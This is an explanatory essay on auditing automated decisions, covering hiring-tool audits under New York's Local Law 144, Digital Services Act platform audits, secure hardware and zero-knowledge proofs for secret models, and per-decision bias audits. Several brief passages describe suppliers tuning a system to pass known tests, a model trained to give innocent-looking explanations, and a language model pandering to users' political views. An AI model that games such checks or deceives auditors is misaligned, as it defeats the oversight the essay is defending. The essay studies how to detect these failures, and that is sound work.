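An auditor who can see only the outputs of the bank's model could still send it a thousand pairs of applications that differ in only one detail, such as a transfer abroad. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access. The results show how the model actually behaves, which may differ from its documentation, and the supplier does not have to reveal how it works.

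A limited number of tests can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are none. The auditor may also be unable to test parts of the system separately. Casper and colleagues warn that a supplier that knows the tests in advance can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

Documentation helps an auditor decide what to test. In the case of the rejected restaurant manager, an auditor who had only the outputs might find that the reliability score predicted little about managers. The scoring company's documents would show the reason, which is that the company designed the score for call-centre staff.

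Casper and colleagues illustrate what full access adds with an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to its users' political views. If she sees only the outputs, she can only collect examples. If she can read the values the model computes internally, she can test whether they differ between conservative and liberal users. If they do not, she has stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently. An auditor could similarly test whether the internal values of the bank's language model differ between customers who have visited a clinic and those who have not.

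Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are imperfect. Most of their evidence concerns large neural networks, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. The bank's own risk model has only three inputs, so an auditor could learn nearly everything about it from a few thousand test cases. The argument for full access is much stronger for the language model that produces one of those inputs.

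### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

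An impact ratio would not reveal the disparity in the benefits agency's wrongful refusals. The agency approves 90 per cent of entitled employees and 85 per cent of entitled freelancers. If the same share of each group is entitled and the agency approves nobody else, the ratio is 0.94. An auditor could truthfully report this reassuring figure even though the agency wrongly refuses entitled freelancers one and a half times as often as entitled employees.

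Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for them and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The investigators could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

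An employer that says its recruiters' opinions count for more than the score needs no audit, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Article 22 of the GDPR gives banks a similar reason to claim that their staff were involved in a decision.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applications, although not all of it scores people.

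An applicant would have learned little from many of the audits. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, which is an extreme assumption. The share would be 28 per cent if they resembled the other applicants.

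Some auditors used invented data. In one case they generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results do not show how the tool treats anyone. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer's published audit may include none of its own decisions. JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted reports on HireVue's software that appeared to repeat some of the same results.

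Of the published audits, 53 per cent contained at least one unfavourable result, a ratio below 0.8. But employers who expected bad results may not have published their audits.

The city's enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

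### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. These companies make automated decisions about people when they remove posts or suspend accounts. The Act also requires qualified staff to supervise the companies' answers to complaints, so an auditor can check whether this human review works.

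Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, in 2024, received negative opinions. Only Wikipedia avoided negative conclusions that year, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025 the Act covered 23 platforms, and 19 received negative opinions. Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive opinion with comments, while Temu and XNXX had not published their audit reports when the others did.

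KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, calculates a much lower share of negative opinions, 11 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second. Both counts can be right if KPMG counted opinions on individual duties, because a platform that meets nearly all of them can still get a negative overall opinion for failing one.

The auditors were most cautious about questions that required judgement. The Act obliges platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms to society such as damage to elections or public health. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a remedy. X was the only platform to receive negative opinions on these duties. Auditors also issued four disclaimers, meaning they gave no opinion, for companies that the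 European Commission was investigating. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law, especially on systems that recommend content.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four first-round audit reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found significant inconsistencies in how auditors assessed algorithms. A positive opinion on one platform may therefore be based on less testing than a negative opinion on another.

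Platforms can remove material from the public version of an audit report if it would reveal confidential information, expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission says they may do this only exceptionally and must justify every redaction. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites Pinterest's first audit report, whose file name includes "with Redactions". Regulators receive the complete report, but a user with a suspended account can read only the public version.

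The Act also lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Researchers may therefore examine questions that a paid auditor avoided, but they study risks to society rather than one user's suspension.

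### Testing a secret model without revealing it

The simplest way to test a secret model is to let a trusted examiner see it in confidence. Judges do this when they inspect evidence in camera, and Brazil's data protection authority can do it in an audit. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's office, or run test programs on the model through a controlled connection that prevents copying. Auditors could first develop the tests on a mock version.

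Precedents for this include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors, who routinely sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues add that employees may leak more than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Such an examination requires travel, staff time and the company's help, and everyone else has to trust the examiner.

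Secure hardware would let people rely less on an examiner. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read, and a test could use this area.

1. The supplier loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads a test program and test cases.
2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and the program, then runs the test.
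3. It releases only the results and the fingerprint, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the fingerprint.

Some processors that run large language models now have this feature, so the method could work for the model behind the stability number. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. The signed result also covers only the model in the sealed area. To show that the same model was used to refuse a particular applicant, the bank would have to run its real decisions there too and sign each one.

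A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses such proofs to show that an explanation came from the model the bank committed to. The system extends Kroll and colleagues' proposal from decisions to explanations.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights and fixes the settings of the explanation tool LIME. When a customer asks for an explanation, her computer sends a random number. The system combines it with a random number from the bank to choose the small changes that LIME makes to her case, so the bank cannot pick changes that produce a flattering explanation. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof, and her computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

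With standard LIME and a neural network, the bank's server, which had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and it was no larger than 13 kilobytes, so a customer could check it on a phone. A bank with 2,000 refusals would need up to 50 hours on one server to produce the proofs. A version of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite result took almost five minutes per proof.

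The models in these tests were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and 14 to 23 inputs, so they had fewer than a thousand weights, while the language model behind the stability number may have billions. The other models combined only five or six decision trees. Proving an explanation also takes more computation than proving a single decision, because LIME needed the model's results for 300 altered cases in these tests.

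Yadav and colleagues rounded the neural networks' weights to four decimal places to make the networks suitable for proofs. This lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If a bank used the unrounded model for its decisions to avoid this loss, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one that refused the customer.

The proof addresses Le Merrer and Trédan's worry that a company might invent its explanation, but it does not show that the inputs are true. If the credit agency recorded another man's missed payment on the applicant's file, the bank could produce a valid proof of an explanation based on that error. Yadav and colleagues also point out that, before committing to a biased model, a company could train it to produce innocent-looking explanations. A valid proof also does not show that a LIME explanation is complete or that the reason for a refusal is acceptable.

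### What the person refused gets out of it

Local Law 144 itself does very little for a rejected applicant in New York. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. The applicant also cannot sue under Local Law 144 for a missing audit.

An audit may still help her under discrimination law. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. A published ratio of 0.6 could support a claim based on effects. The employer could respond that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory method would work. According to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), federal discrimination law also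 protects applicants whom a tool rejects before any person sees their applications.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. *Null Compliance* calculates the maximum penalty for ignoring the audit requirement at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

An audit of individual decisions would be more useful to her than a group average. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to score every candidate twice. The second time, the auditor replaces protected characteristics, and facts that closely stand in for them, with those of the favoured group. The difference is

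*Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)*

where *s(x)* is the candidate's real score and *s(x′)* is the score after the replacement. If the replacement changes the decision, the auditor flags the case for human review. In one example, a candidate scored 28.1 and the model rejected her, but her score rose to 66.3 when the auditor treated her as a young white man.

Barach, an independent researcher, tested the method on models he had trained, using census data on incomes and the COMPAS data on reoffending. In the census test, a high income counted as getting through to the next round. Giving everyone the favoured group's characteristics changed 8.0 per cent of the decisions, but only 0.90 per cent were rejections that became acceptances. Surprisingly, the others were acceptances that became rejections.

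He reports that reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest differences would find 55 per cent of the wronged candidates, compared with 6 per cent if reviewers picked cases by group. But he counts a candidate as wronged if the replacement turns their rejection into an acceptance, so the auditor could list all of them, about 130 people out of 14,653. The list would still help an employer with too few reviewers, but it shows only what the chosen characteristics changed, not whom the employer should have hired.

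The method's explanations are less reliable than its flags. For the candidate who scored 28.1, the explanation attributed 21.5 points to her sex, age and race, but her score had changed by 38.1 points. Barach calculates the explanation from a simplified model, which can differ from the real one.

Someone must also decide which facts stand in for a protected characteristic. When Barach corrected every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. His models had separate fields for sex and race, which are easy to replace. A tool that reads CVs may infer sex or race from a name, a college or a career break, and replacing all of these would mean writing a different CV.

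### Going back to old decisions

Neither Local Law 144 nor the Digital Services Act gives people a general right to have past decisions reopened after an unfavorable audit. A platform that receives a negative audit opinion must report what it will change or explain why it will not, which mainly helps future users.

Whether an organisation can reopen decisions depends on what the audit finds. If the benefits agency's software misread invoices with a comma in the amount, the agency could correct the fault, rerun its old cases and write to everyone whose result changed. It would need to have kept the inputs and the version of the model it used. A state can review old cases on a large scale, as Michigan did with some 62,000 fraud findings by its unemployment system.

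A gap between error rates of 10 and 15 per cent does not show which freelancers were wrongly refused. The agency would have to reassess everyone it refused, or at least invite them all to ask for a review and explain why it was inviting them. Invitations would take less work, but the Dutch survey suggests that many people never complain even when they can. If someone else now holds the job, a wrongly refused freelancer can usually get at most compensation or another interview.

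An audit would help the applicant refused at 0.31 most if it came before his review. If the reviewer knew from the audit that the stability number was often wrong for freelancers, she could set it aside and ask for other evidence. A legislature could require organisations to give audit findings to their reviewers. This would cost little and would not expose trade secrets to competitors.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

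Critics object that an auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it. Under New York City's Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the software's supplier and must not have helped to develop or use the tool. But Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* notes that the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor who wants to be rehired can meet these conditions and still be reluctant to disappoint a client.

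Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They also mention the risk of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a doubtful system look sound.

Defenders of audits can cite the Digital Services Act, under which 18 of 19 platforms received negative opinions from auditors they had paid. Payment therefore does not always buy a favorable opinion. The Act lists many specific duties for auditors to check, which makes an obvious failure harder to overlook. The same auditors were more timid where the Act left room for interpretation, which suggests that a narrow or vague brief can weaken an audit as much as a conflict of interest can.

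Companies also pay their own financial auditors. Casper and colleagues describe how the United States registers auditors of public companies, holds them to common standards and restricts conflicts of interest. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the company. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that regulators keep all audits in one public place, so that employers cannot quietly replace an old audit, and that auditors test for bias against more groups. The comptroller's review in New York shows what a second reader can achieve with public documents.

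These changes would make audits more honest, but even an honest auditor examines only what she is asked to examine. If hiring software rejects someone because of a disability, an audit that covers only sex and race bias will not help that person, however independent the auditor is.

### A trial with planted faults

Researchers could compare audits and reviews by planting known faults in copies of several decision systems. Some copies would wrongly refuse one group more often, some would contain false records about individuals, and some would have no planted faults. Researchers would randomly assign each team of auditors to get outputs only, outputs with documentation, or full access. A company would choose and pay half the teams, and a regulator would appoint the others. Meanwhile, human reviewers would handle complaints about the same decisions.

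The researchers would count the faults and false alarms in each group, the cost, and how many wrongly refused people got their decisions changed. If teams that saw only the outputs found nearly as many faults as those with full access, suppliers could keep their models secret with little harm to the public. If teams paid by the company missed many more faults, legislators should let regulators choose the auditors. If the audits exposed most of the faults but hardly anyone's decision changed, the law would need to make organisations go back to the people they had refused.
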